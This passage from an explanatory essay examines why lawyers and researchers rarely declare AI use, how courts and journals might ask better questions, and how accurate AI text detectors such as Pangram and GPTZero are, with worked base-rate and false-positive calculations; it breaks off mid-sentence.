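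The court discovered the undeclared AI use only because the tool had invented cases. If the lawyer had checked the citations and replaced the false ones, almost certainly nobody would have noticed the failure to declare. The court relies on opposing lawyers to do most of the checking, but in this case they did not report a problem.

Crampton called the $100 order a signal and warned that the court would not hesitate to order higher costs or start contempt proceedings against lawyers who ignored the rule. Very few lawyers were making declarations in October 2025, when Schmitz (2025) reported the warning in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*. The court has since become stricter, at least about invented cases. In March 2026, it ordered a national Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer to pay costs on a higher scale, as Singh (2026)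 reports in *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*.

### Why people stay silent

Some authors don't know they have anything to declare, because they may not notice the AI built into their ordinary software. Those who do notice rarely keep a record as they work. Avi Staiman gives these explanations in The Scholarly Kitchen. Staiman has trained more than 30,000 researchers in the responsible use of AI and owns a company that edits and translates their papers. The evidence is what researchers say in training sessions, not a survey, but they had little to gain by admitting this.

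Others know that they used AI but disagree about which uses they need to declare. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI use if he could have done the task himself and the model only made it faster. Diner gave Canadian litigants almost the opposite advice, which was to declare AI use if AI is doing something that they would previously have done themselves. Both tests are sensible. Under the researcher's test, authors declare work that they couldn't have done themselves and may be unable to check, while under Diner's they declare work that they have handed over. An honest person could follow either test, and a blank form doesn't show which one the gatekeeper has in mind.

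Even a detailed explanation leaves some cases unclear. Seventeen months after the Federal Court introduced its rule, and six months after Diner's video, a representative of intellectual property lawyers was still asking the judges when a declaration was necessary.

Declaring can also take a lot of work. He and Bu's own declaration runs to three paragraphs. They name the models they used to classify policies, find disclosures and sort journals into fields, report how long the inputs were, and add that they used other models to polish some of the language. Few authors would write such a good declaration for a journal that might not read it.

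According to Staiman, however, the main reason researchers don't declare AI use is fear. A paper has to get past several editors and reviewers, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. This fear has some basis, because many researchers distrust other people's AI use while trusting their own. Staiman compares them to drivers who decide for themselves whether they are fit to drive after a few drinks. Researchers without an established reputation have the most to lose. Some researchers also see AI writing as a kind of plagiarism, so they try to hide it even where the journal allows it. Staiman's company gets a growing number of requests to remove signs of AI use.

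He and Bu suspect that authors have the same fear, and cite research suggesting that it is justified. Schilke and Reimann (2025) conclude in *The Transparency Dilemma* that disclosing AI use erodes trust in the person who discloses it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* that people judge others less favourably for using AI. Neither finding establishes how much a declaration lowers a paper's chance of acceptance. An editor judges the whole manuscript, and may care more about the results than about a line in the acknowledgements. But authors decide whether to declare AI use before they know how the editor will react, so expecting a penalty can keep them silent even where none exists.

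The Federal Court's promise was meant to remove this fear, but it can bind only the court. A lawyer may worry less about the judge than about a client who reads the declaration in the first paragraph and questions the fee, or an opponent who, as the court intends, now looks for mistakes.

Finally, silence is usually safe. Let *s* be what a submitter expects to lose by declaring, *q* the chance that someone discovers an undeclared use, and *F* the loss if that happens. A purely self-interested submitter declares only if

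*s* < *q* × *F*

If gatekeepers discover one undeclared use in 100, the penalty has to be more than 100 times as bad as the stigma to make declaring worthwhile. A $100 order would then persuade only lawyers who expected a declaration to cost them less than a dollar. This calculation leaves out the embarrassment of appearing in a published judgment, which probably hurts more than the fine, and the many people who tell the truth because they think they should. But it helps explain why the court has had so little success in getting lawyers to declare AI use. The promise was meant to lower the stigma, *s*, and the threats of costs and contempt raise the penalty, *F*. Neither changes the chance of discovery, *q*, which is close to zero for anyone who checks their citations. Harsher penalties may therefore lead lawyers to verify what AI gives them, which is valuable, without producing many more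 declarations.

### Asking a better question

The easiest improvement is to name the uses that matter. JAMA Network's updated guidance includes a table showing which AI uses are acceptable, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance* (2026). The journals' own researchers had suggested that declaration rates might be low because authors disagree about which uses they should disclose, and the table addresses that disagreement. Glynn wants journals to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends. Requiring authors to declare every correction would remove that doubt, but it would make the important declarations hard to find among thousands about punctuation. Journals could instead ask about actions that authors will remember, such as pasting in an AI-generated paragraph or using a model to choose the statistical test.

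Requiring everyone to answer the question at submission probably also helps. When BMJ Group did this, 5.7% of manuscripts came with declarations of AI use, about 13 times the 0.43% that He and Bu found in papers from early 2025. Much of this difference may have other causes, because BMJ Group's figure covers any use of AI in submitted medical manuscripts, while He and Bu counted only help with writing in published papers from all fields. Still, authors can more easily forget to add a statement to the acknowledgements than skip a compulsory question. A publisher could run a simple, fair trial by randomly showing authors either a general question or a list of tasks and comparing the answers.

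Journals could reduce authors' fear of declaring AI use by withholding declarations from reviewers until they have made their recommendations. Staiman asks publishers to at least state clearly whether AI use will affect the review. But withholding declarations would prevent reviewers from using them to decide what to check. That matters little if a model corrected the grammar but a lot if it analysed the data, so a journal might show reviewers only declarations about data analysis.

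A gatekeeper that mainly cares about accuracy can ask about accuracy instead of AI. Ontario requires the lawyer who files a written argument to certify that they are satisfied that every authority in it is authentic. Signing carries no stigma, since every lawyer has to do it, and the other side can check the certificate by looking up the cases. A lawyer who trusts an AI tool too much may still sign without checking, but can no longer claim that they weren't asked about the authorities. Other Canadian courts make checking easier. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Lawyer survey*, reports that Quebec's Court of Appeal encourages litigants to link to a credible source for each case they cite. The Provincial Court of British Columbia also asks for links, and litigants there must disclose the extent of their AI use if a judge asks.

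A literary prize can't borrow this solution, because its organisers want to know precisely what Ontario's certificate leaves out: who wrote the words.

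## Screening text with AI detectors

Since few submitters declare AI use, some gatekeepers run submissions through AI detectors. The best commercial detectors almost never flag text from before ChatGPT, and they catch nearly everything a chatbot writes from a plain request. They are much worse at determining how much a person and a model each contributed to a text they wrote together, which many rules on AI depend on.

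### How a detector works

Early detectors measured how predictable a text is. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and mostly picking likely ones. A detector can therefore feed a text to a model, look up the probability *p* that the model gave to each word the writer actually used, and combine the probabilities of all *n* words into a single number called perplexity:

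perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If the model gives each word in a text a probability of 1 in 10, the text's perplexity is 10, and at 1 in 50 it is 50. The detector flags texts with low perplexity, on the theory that people choose unexpected words more often than models do. Later tools refined the measure. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether a passage is more probable than many slightly different versions of it, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two models.

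Human writing can be predictable too. Texts that a model was trained on are also unusually predictable to it, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). This may be why, in late 2022, a detector gave 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from the science blogger Janelle Shane's own 2019 book. The method also works poorly in some languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which presents a competing detector, reports that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars largely fail on Chinese, Arabic, Greek and other non-Latin scripts, because models break words in these scripts into more fragments and their probability estimates become unstable.

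Most current commercial detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers collect human texts, have models write a counterpart to each one, and train the classifier to tell them apart. Because both texts in a pair cover the same subject, the classifier has to learn from how they are written. The developers of Pangram, the detector that appears most often in recent studies, then search for human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI writing and retrain it on those. GPTZero, one of Pangram's main competitors, still relies on perplexity and how much perplexity varies across a text, according to the research group Epoch AI.

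Some classifiers also estimate how heavily a model edited a text. To build one, Pangram had models edit human writing lightly, moderately or heavily, and measured how far each result was from the original. A gatekeeper doesn't have the original, so the detector has to estimate the amount of editing from the submitted text alone. Pangram 3.1, released in January 2026, needs at least 75 words. It splits a text into sections called windows and labels each one human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated (Pangram, 2026).

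### What "100% AI" means

According to the chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track, who screened their 2026 submissions with Pangram, a paper's score is the percentage of its windows that the detector flags. Windows are passages of 250 to 350 words by default. Pangram flags a window if it estimates a probability above 0.75 that the window contains AI-generated text. A paper can therefore score 100% even if people wrote part of every window and the detector is uncertain.

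The chairs found that 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. When they reran the test with windows of about 100 words, only 2.2% did. Smaller windows pinpoint flagged text more precisely, but they also weaken the detector. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, all of which scored 100% with the default windows. With 100-word windows, they averaged 91% and none reached 100%. An accused author therefore can't interpret a score well without knowing the window size.

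A high score also doesn't show whether the ideas in a paper came from AI. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, imagines a conference where 40% of authors do their own thinking and writing, 40% leave much of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A nearly perfect detector flags the last two groups, so a third of the flagged papers contain the authors' own ideas. All the flags are correct under a ban on AI-written text, but under a rule about original ideas, like the NIH's, a third of the flagged authors did nothing wrong.

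### Text by a person or a model alone

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran the independent test most favourable to detectors. The two University of Chicago researchers collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novel excerpts, news, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. They had four models each write a counterpart to every passage, then tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. The results below count a score of 0.5 or more as a flag.

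| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The open-source detector missed few AI passages only because it flagged almost everything. Pangram performed best overall, as it did in the company's own *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). But half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, which are very different from typical journal submissions.

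Epoch AI used more varied human writing and the detector versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, or about one in ten of the fiction. Of 297 passages that models wrote from a plain request, Pangram missed none, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. The detectors did worse when the models imitated a particular author's style, missing 10% to 18% of passages overall and at least 24% in scientific writing.

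*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which neither Pangram nor GPTZero wrongly flagged any of 200 human texts from before 2022. Across the three tests, Pangram wrongly flagged none of about 2,700 texts. If these were a random sample of human writing, one could be 95% confident that its false positive rate was below roughly 1 in 900. That is low, but the tests are too small to confirm the rate of 1 in 10,000 that the company claimed for earlier versions, or the rate of about 1 in 24,000 that it claims for its newest version, Pangram 4, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Old published texts may also have been in the detectors' training data, which would make the detectors look better than they are on new submissions.

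### Flags on recent abstracts

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in four fields. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The rates varied widely between fields.

| Field, 2023–25 | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
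|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

Nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI, so these flags are not proven errors, and Karr and colleagues report flag rates rather than false positive rates. The detectors flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which suggests that they don't mistake ordinary theological prose for AI and that many of the recent flags were correct. He and Bu's word counts, which don't depend on a commercial detector, also implied that AI accounted for about 17% of the content of abstracts in early 2025.

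Karr and colleagues see a risk for authors in the humanities and social sciences, because detector scores were higher for text with long words and formal academic vocabulary. But they calculated this on the original abstracts and AI rewrites together, so the pattern may only reflect AI models' tendency to use long words. Some academics may now write more like chatbots because they read so much chatbot prose. A detector would flag them, and tests on abstracts from 2013 can't measure how often that happens.

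### AI-polished text

Peer reviews provide the clearest evidence on mixed authorship. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) started with 3,499 human-written conference reviews from 2013 to 2017. They had models polish these reviews, expand the main points from them, or write new reviews of the same papers, for a total of 50,156 reviews. Pangram and GPTZero could label a review "AI", "mixed" or "human". The table gives the share they labelled "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied instructions.

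| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| As above, with extra advice on good reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% |

Where a conference allows polishing, the reviewers in the second row have followed the rules. Saha and colleagues consider even a 3% rate of false accusations too high. An honest reviewer's risk of being falsely accused also depended on which model they used for polishing. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B, a smaller open model.

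Under a complete ban, polishing a review with AI is a breach, so labelling a polished review "human" is a mistake, and the gatekeeper can act on "mixed" labels as well. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of the polished reviews "human", but Pangram labelled 74.7% of them "human", so a gatekeeper using Pangram would have missed most of these reviewers.

Saha and colleagues found that models told to polish a review sometimes added new points, especially if the reviewer uploaded the paper, set a generous word limit or forgot to tell the model to keep the content unchanged. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews polished under these conditions as AI. A reviewer may therefore submit a model's opinions while trying to follow the rules.

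Karr and colleagues got far higher rates from what they called light edits. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each abstract, and Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. But when the NeurIPS chairs tried proofreading, copy-editing and even translation on passages from ten papers, Pangram flagged none of the results. In the company's own test, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, Pangram 3 labelled 0.18% of AI-polished human writing as fully AI, and Pangram 4 labelled 0.01%.

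These results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests covered different kinds of "polishing". Karr and colleagues let the model rewrite freely as long as it changed something. Saha and colleagues told it to preserve the meaning and structure, and threw out any review that grew by more than a quarter. Saha and colleagues also counted only the label "AI" as a flag, whereas Karr and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.5. The company's test included edits by the writing assistant Grammarly, and edits of this kind were the only polishing that Saha and colleagues found rarely caused false flags. A gatekeeper that allows polishing needs to test a detector on the edits its rule permits, because a published figure may be based on different ones.

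Detecting that a model contributed to a text is easier than measuring how much it contributed. In a June 2026 test that NPR describes, researchers gave four detectors 160 academic papers. Pangram did best, recognising AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI text and in 37 of 40 AI-written papers that a person had rewritten. Detecting AI use in such papers is much more useful for enforcing a complete ban than for enforcing a rule that allows AI editing.

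### The claim about ICLR

In late 2025, the company behind Pangram screened the public peer reviews for ICLR 2026 and announced that 21% were fully AI-generated. The claim got wide attention, including in Nature. Saha and colleagues object that the figure probably includes many reviews that a person and a model wrote together, because Pangram labels most such reviews "AI" instead of "mixed" once the model has done more than polish the text.

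Careful polishing can't explain much of the 21%. Even if every reviewer had written their own review and had a model polish it, an error rate of 3.1% would account for only about three percentage points. Looser polishing could explain more. If half the reviewers had done it and Pangram had labelled 20% of their reviews as AI, that would add ten points. If many reviewers had listed their main points and asked a chatbot to expand them, nearly all of those reviews would have counted as fully AI-generated.

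The objection is convincing against the word "fully", but it is weaker as a defense against the charge that reviewers broke the rules. Saha and colleagues themselves treat expanding a few notes into a full review as a breach of a polishing-only policy, because the model in their test made the notes about four times as long. The 21% is therefore better read as an estimate of the share of reviews with a large AI contribution than as a count of reviewers who never formed an opinion of the paper.

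### Why error rates vary

A detector's accuracy figure is an average over one collection of texts. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, written in response to the accusation against the Caine Prize winner, Emily (2026) discusses what such a figure means for a particular text. That depends partly on how closely the text resembles the ones in the test.

Detectors are less reliable on short text. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram, which made no mistakes on human novel excerpts, wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human passages under 50 words. A short passage contains few choices of wording for a detector to analyze. Detectors are therefore a poor fit for short answers on application forms or poetry contest entries.

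Detection rates also vary by genre. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study by researchers with their own detector, tested Pangram 4 at a setting that flags 0.1% of human texts. Pangram 4 caught 87% of AI-written prose but only 66% of AI-written mathematical proofs. It caught 88% of the proofs when given the LaTeX source, the code mathematicians use to typeset their papers. A mathematics journal that screens plain text extracted from PDFs may therefore miss a much larger share of AI-written submissions than a history journal using the same detector.

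Ordinary web pages are even harder to screen. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open Pangram model set to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark. Among the pages used as a control, the model flagged 4.5% of the English ones and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The paper notes that its method overstates the error, but the gap is still a reason for caution when screening multilingual submissions.

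Detectors also have to keep up with new models. In the peer-review test, Fast-DetectGPT caught nearly all the AI reviews by two older models, but only about 70% of fully AI-generated reviews when the test included newer models and varied instructions. Training a classifier on peer reviews didn't solve this. Saha and colleagues trained one that wrongly flagged 1.4% of polished reviews when its training data included output from every model in the test. When they left Qwen-3-30B out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews polished by that model. Conference organisers can't know in advance which models their reviewers will use.

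A detector flags text whose score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more honest writers' work. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a gatekeeper choose the highest false positive rate it can accept, set each detector's threshold to stay within that limit, and then compare how much AI text each one misses. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram could keep to a false positive rate of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text.

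Changing Pangram's threshold often makes little difference. Its scores clustered at 0 and 1 in a study of literary writing, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). When Karr and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent abstracts flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%. Deciding which labels count as a flag can matter more. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports few false "AI" labels on application essays from before ChatGPT. But when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Applicants who submitted several essays could be falsely flagged on any of them.

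Gatekeepers can reduce false flags by using their own old submissions to set a detector's threshold. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), setting a Kazakh detector's threshold on local human writing that was not in its training data cut false flags from 76 to 8 per 1,000 passages. The sample was small, so the true figure after the change could be anywhere from 1 to 37, but a journal or prize can easily collect old submissions.

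A second detector can also help, though it won't show which detector is right when the two disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a test of GPTZero on 1,000 articles that Pangram had already labelled. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the 500 "human" articles but only 392 of the 500 "AI" ones. Gatekeepers who act only when both detectors flag a text would spare some honest writers but let more AI text through.

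All these rates assume that nobody has tried to disguise the text. When the text had first been run through a commercial rewriting tool, Pangram labelled only 45% of fully AI-generated reviews "AI" in Saha and colleagues' test, and under 4% of AI-rewritten abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test.

### Writers who use English as a second language

In the best-known study of bias, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested the detectors of the time on English essays. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays by non-native writers, but they judged those by native writers almost perfectly. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, still relies on this result to argue that detectors discriminate. The bias probably arises because people writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar constructions. These make their text predictable, or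 low in perplexity, which detectors that measure perplexity treat as a sign of machine writing.

It would be wrong to apply the 61.3% to today's classifiers, but there is little direct evidence to replace it. Jabarian and Imas didn't report separate results for non-native writers, Epoch AI used well-known authors, and Karr and colleagues say they didn't evaluate multilingual writers as a group. Saha and colleagues studied reviews from international conferences, so many of the reviewers had probably learned English as a second language. Pangram flagged none of the unaided reviews, which is encouraging, though experienced scientists may write more fluently than the students whose essays detectors wrongly flagged in 2023.

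Some African writers argue that detectors penalise the careful, formal English they learned. Whitcomb (2026) reports in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* that another blogger ran Pangram on 150 articles published in the Pan African Review before 2024, and that it flagged none. A sample of 150 can't rule out a false positive rate of 1% or 2%, Pangram may have trained on some of the articles, and many of the contributors presumably grew up with English. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that Pangram regularly flags formal African prose as AI-generated.

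Non-native writers may now be at greater risk of false flags because of the tools they use. A scientist who has a chatbot translate a Korean draft or repair awkward English produces AI-polished text. Saha and colleagues found that text translated by a model was falsely labeled "AI" about as often as text polished in other ways. If non-native writers use such help more often than native writers, they will receive more false flags under a rule that allows this help, even if the detector treats everyone's unaided writing equally.

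### Expert readers

Some people can identify AI text accurately without software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge 300 nonfiction articles and explain each decision in a paragraph. Those who rarely used chatbots did little better than chance. But when five people who often used them for writing voted on each article, the majority was wrong about only one of the 300. Their majority vote was more accurate than most of the detectors tested, even on text altered to escape detection.

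The result depended on choosing experienced chatbot users and combining five opinions, so it doesn't show that one editor's suspicion about a story is probably right. An editor reading alone should expect to make more mistakes. Chatbots have also improved since the study, so the habits those readers had learned to recognise may be less common now.

The bigger obstacle is the amount of reading. Having five people read each of the 42,152 papers arXiv received in October 2026 would have taken more than 210,000 readings, or about a thousand for each of the 205 moderators it had in 2023. A small prize could have five people read each text on its shortlist, but larger gatekeepers would have to use software to choose which texts the experts read. An expert, unlike software that only returns a score, can give reasons that an accused author can answer, such as a repeated turn of phrase or a quotation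 from a person who doesn't seem to exist.

### Who uses detectors

The academic publisher Wiley uses a detector but tells editors not to base decisions mainly on it, because it can produce false positives. *Journals Are Using AI Submission Screening*, a article from Manusights, which sells manuscript checks, reported in July 2026 that Wiley advises editors to weigh the result alongside reference checks, plagiarism checks, other warning signs and their own expert judgement. This advice is sensible, but it leaves unclear how much a high score should count when every other check comes back clean. Wiley's screening system runs more than 30 kinds of check and handles more than 10,000 manuscripts a month for over 1,000 journals.

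The NeurIPS position paper track relied much more on its detector. Using the smaller 100-word windows, the chairs rejected 77 papers solely because Pangram had flagged at least 90% of the text. They rejected another 79 because it had flagged at least 80% and an author's other submissions also looked suspicious. For 22 papers, the threshold was 50% because the authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing. Altogether, the chairs rejected 18.4% of submissions this way.

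The 3% error rate for polished peer reviews doesn't show that these rejections were wrong, because most of the reviews fit into a single window, whereas a paper fills many. If errors were independent, a detector that errs on 3% of windows would almost never wrongly flag most of a paper. But the windows of a paper usually share an author, and a style that misleads the detector in one window may mislead it in the rest. Saha and colleagues make both points and conclude that they can't infer anything certain about whole papers from their error rate. The chairs had some reassurance from an older conference on the social effects of computing, whose 159 papers from 2022 all scored below 50%.

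Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't screen stories with detectors, although submissions doubled between 2021 and early 2023 and AI has increased his workload by an estimated 30%. Clarke told NPR that some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he said. A magazine can easily follow this advice because it never has to explain why it turned down a story, whereas a court or a research funder usually has to give reasons.

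Universities have gone furthest in refusing detectors. In November 2026, Ansari published a survey of 55 policy documents, most of them from universities and about ten from publishers or editorial bodies. Thirty-two didn't mention detectors. Of the 23 that did, 16 told staff to avoid detectors or banned them, five allowed the results only as an indication, and one relied on supervised or locked-down conditions instead. Only United Arab Emirates University required staff to use them.

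The survey isn't a representative count. Nearly half of the documents were British, and nine came from King's College London alone. Ansari was also the only person to check the classifications an AI model proposed. Ansari's case against detectors rests mainly on two studies from 2023, one by Liang and colleagues, and the best detectors have improved a great deal since then. Universities have another reason to manage without detectors, because they can give a student a supervised exam or ask questions face to face, neither of which is easy for a journal with authors in fifty countries.

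## Working out how many people a screen will wrongly flag

Detector companies advertise how rarely their software errs on human writing. Before buying a detector, a gatekeeper also needs to know what share of the people it flags will have broken the rule. That depends on the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*:

share of flags that are correct = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

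The numerator is the share of all submissions that the screen rightly flags, and the denominator adds the share that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a contest receives 10,000 stories, 2% of them break its ban on AI, and a detector catches 90% of those. It flags 180 of the 200 AI-written stories. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 other stories, so only about 65% of its flags are correct. The table shows how the result changes with the two rates that matter most.

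| Stories that break the ban | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 180 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |

When the base rate is about as low as the false positive rate, roughly half of the flags are wrong. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia give the example of a conference with 20,000 submissions, 1% of which break the rule. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 160 rule-breakers and 198 honest authors.

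*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) traces much of the confusion to two probabilities that sound alike: the chance that a detector flags an AI-written essay, and the chance that a flagged essay is AI-written. Schnell imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, 16% of its flags are correct. That share rises to 95% if half of the essays are AI-written.

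The same calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds:

odds of a breach after a flag = odds before the flag × (*d* / *f*)

In the contest, the odds before a flag are 1 to 49, and *d*/*f* is 90, so the odds after a flag are 90 to 49, or a 65% chance that a model wrote the text. Working in odds also helps with a score such as "98% AI". Schnell warns that such a number may not be a probability. Even if it is, it may hold only for a test collection in which half the texts were AI-written. In that collection, a 98% score raises the odds from even to 49 to 1, a factor of 49. In the contest, the same factor would turn odds of 1 to 49 into even odds, or a 50% chance that a model wrote the text.

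### Estimating the base rate

The contest's organisers can only assume that 2% of entries break the ban, and published figures from other settings vary widely. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, by the British higher education think tank HEPI, reports that 12% of UK undergraduates in its 2026 survey put AI text straight into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. The Hoshi award, a Japanese short story prize that allows AI, counted 491 of its 2,107 entries (23%) as partly AI-created in 2026, according to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero flagged at least one essay by 56% of the 2025 applicants to an American master's programme. All of them had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI.

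If a screen caught 90% of AI-generated submissions and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 74% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 3%, and 99% at a base rate of 56%. The two base rates also measure different things. For example, the Hoshi organisers counted one winning story as AI-assisted although its author had apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease.

A gatekeeper can estimate its own base rate by screening a batch of submissions without acting on the results. If the screen flags a share *g* of them, then

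*b* = (*g* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The contest's detector flags 278 of 10,000 stories, or 2.78%, which gives the correct base rate of 2%. But when few people break the rule, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the actual false positive rate is 2%, the 278 flags imply a base rate of 0.9%, and only 29% of them are correct.

The master's programme could be more confident because GPTZero flagged almost none of its essays from before ChatGPT. False flags therefore can't explain much of the 56%, unless honest applicants' writing has changed. The choice of detector matters more for recent journal abstracts, since Pangram flagged far more of them than GPTZero did in Karr and colleagues' test.

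### Very low error rates are hard to prove

Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* compares the company's own false positive rate on academic essays, 0.004%, with the 0.51% that its competitor Turnitin reports. Pangram says a university that receives 100,000 papers a year would get 4 false flags at the first rate and 500 at the second. If 2% of the papers were AI-written and both detectors caught 90% of them, 99.8% of Pangram's flags would be correct, compared with 78% of Turnitin's. However, the two companies measured their rates on different essays.

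Few gatekeepers could check such a claim. To be 95% confident that a false positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 human texts without a single false flag. Jabarian and Imas tried to hold each detector to that limit with 1,992 human passages. In a sample that small, one false flag makes the rate 0.05%, which was Pangram's result. At this setting, Pangram missed only 1% to 2% of AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. Originality.ai missed between 7% and 51%, and GPTZero missed all of them. *SnapJudge* aimed for an even lower rate, 0.005%, but set its threshold on a much larger pool of human writing, including 20,000 arXiv papers.

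A threshold may also flag more human texts than intended when the writers change. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, a simple detector that used features such as sentence length and punctuation was set to flag 1% of human texts in Kazakh, but it flagged 2.2% of new ones. The same increase in the contest would mean 216 wrong flags instead of 98, and fewer than half of the flags would be correct. A gatekeeper also can't rely on another product's rate. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100% when different detectors screened the same academic texts from before ChatGPT.

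### When outsiders scan past winners

Anyone can paste published stories into a detector, and a single flag is enough to start an accusation. If *n* works are all honest and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a scan has a false positive rate of 1%, it has a 99% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 500 honest works, and will wrongly flag five on average. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance of at least one false flag is about 5%. The same calculation applies to one person who submits several texts. If the rate per essay is 1%, an honest applicant with five essays has a 5% chance of at least one false flag.

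*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) describes such a scan of all the stories that had won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize since 2012. The scan followed an accusation that the 2026 Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir, had used AI. Pangram concluded that three of the stories, including Nazir's, involved at least some AI. The prize had five regional winners in 2026 (Commonwealth Foundation, *Revisit the 2026 prize*). If it had five every year, the scan covered about 75 stories.

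If all 75 were honest, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have a 53% chance of flagging at least one and a 4% chance of flagging three or more. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance of three or more would be about one in 15 million. So if Pangram's false positive rate on this kind of fiction is as low as the company claims, unrelated errors are unlikely to explain all three flags. But errors may be related, because stories that win the same prize can share a style. The calculation also can't show whether a particular flagged author used AI. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI.

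Such a scan resembles what lawyers call a cold hit, in which police identify a suspect only by searching a DNA database. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, some American appellate courts have accepted a cold hit as sufficient evidence for a conviction. In one of these cases, the judge wrote of a one-in-a-quintillion likelihood that someone else had left the DNA, which is far greater certainty than any AI detector can provide.

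A flagged story is more likely to be AI-written if there was already a reason to suspect it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written stories and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If an editor already saw a 20% chance that a story was AI-written, a flag raises that chance to 96%. If the only thing known about the story is that it was one of 500 winners, 1% of which were AI-written, a flag raises the chance to only 48%.

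### How sure a gatekeeper should be before acting

Let *C*₁ be the cost of punishing an innocent person, *C*₂ the cost of missing a breach, and *p* the probability that the person broke the rule. Punishing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*₁, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *C*₂. The gatekeeper should therefore act only if

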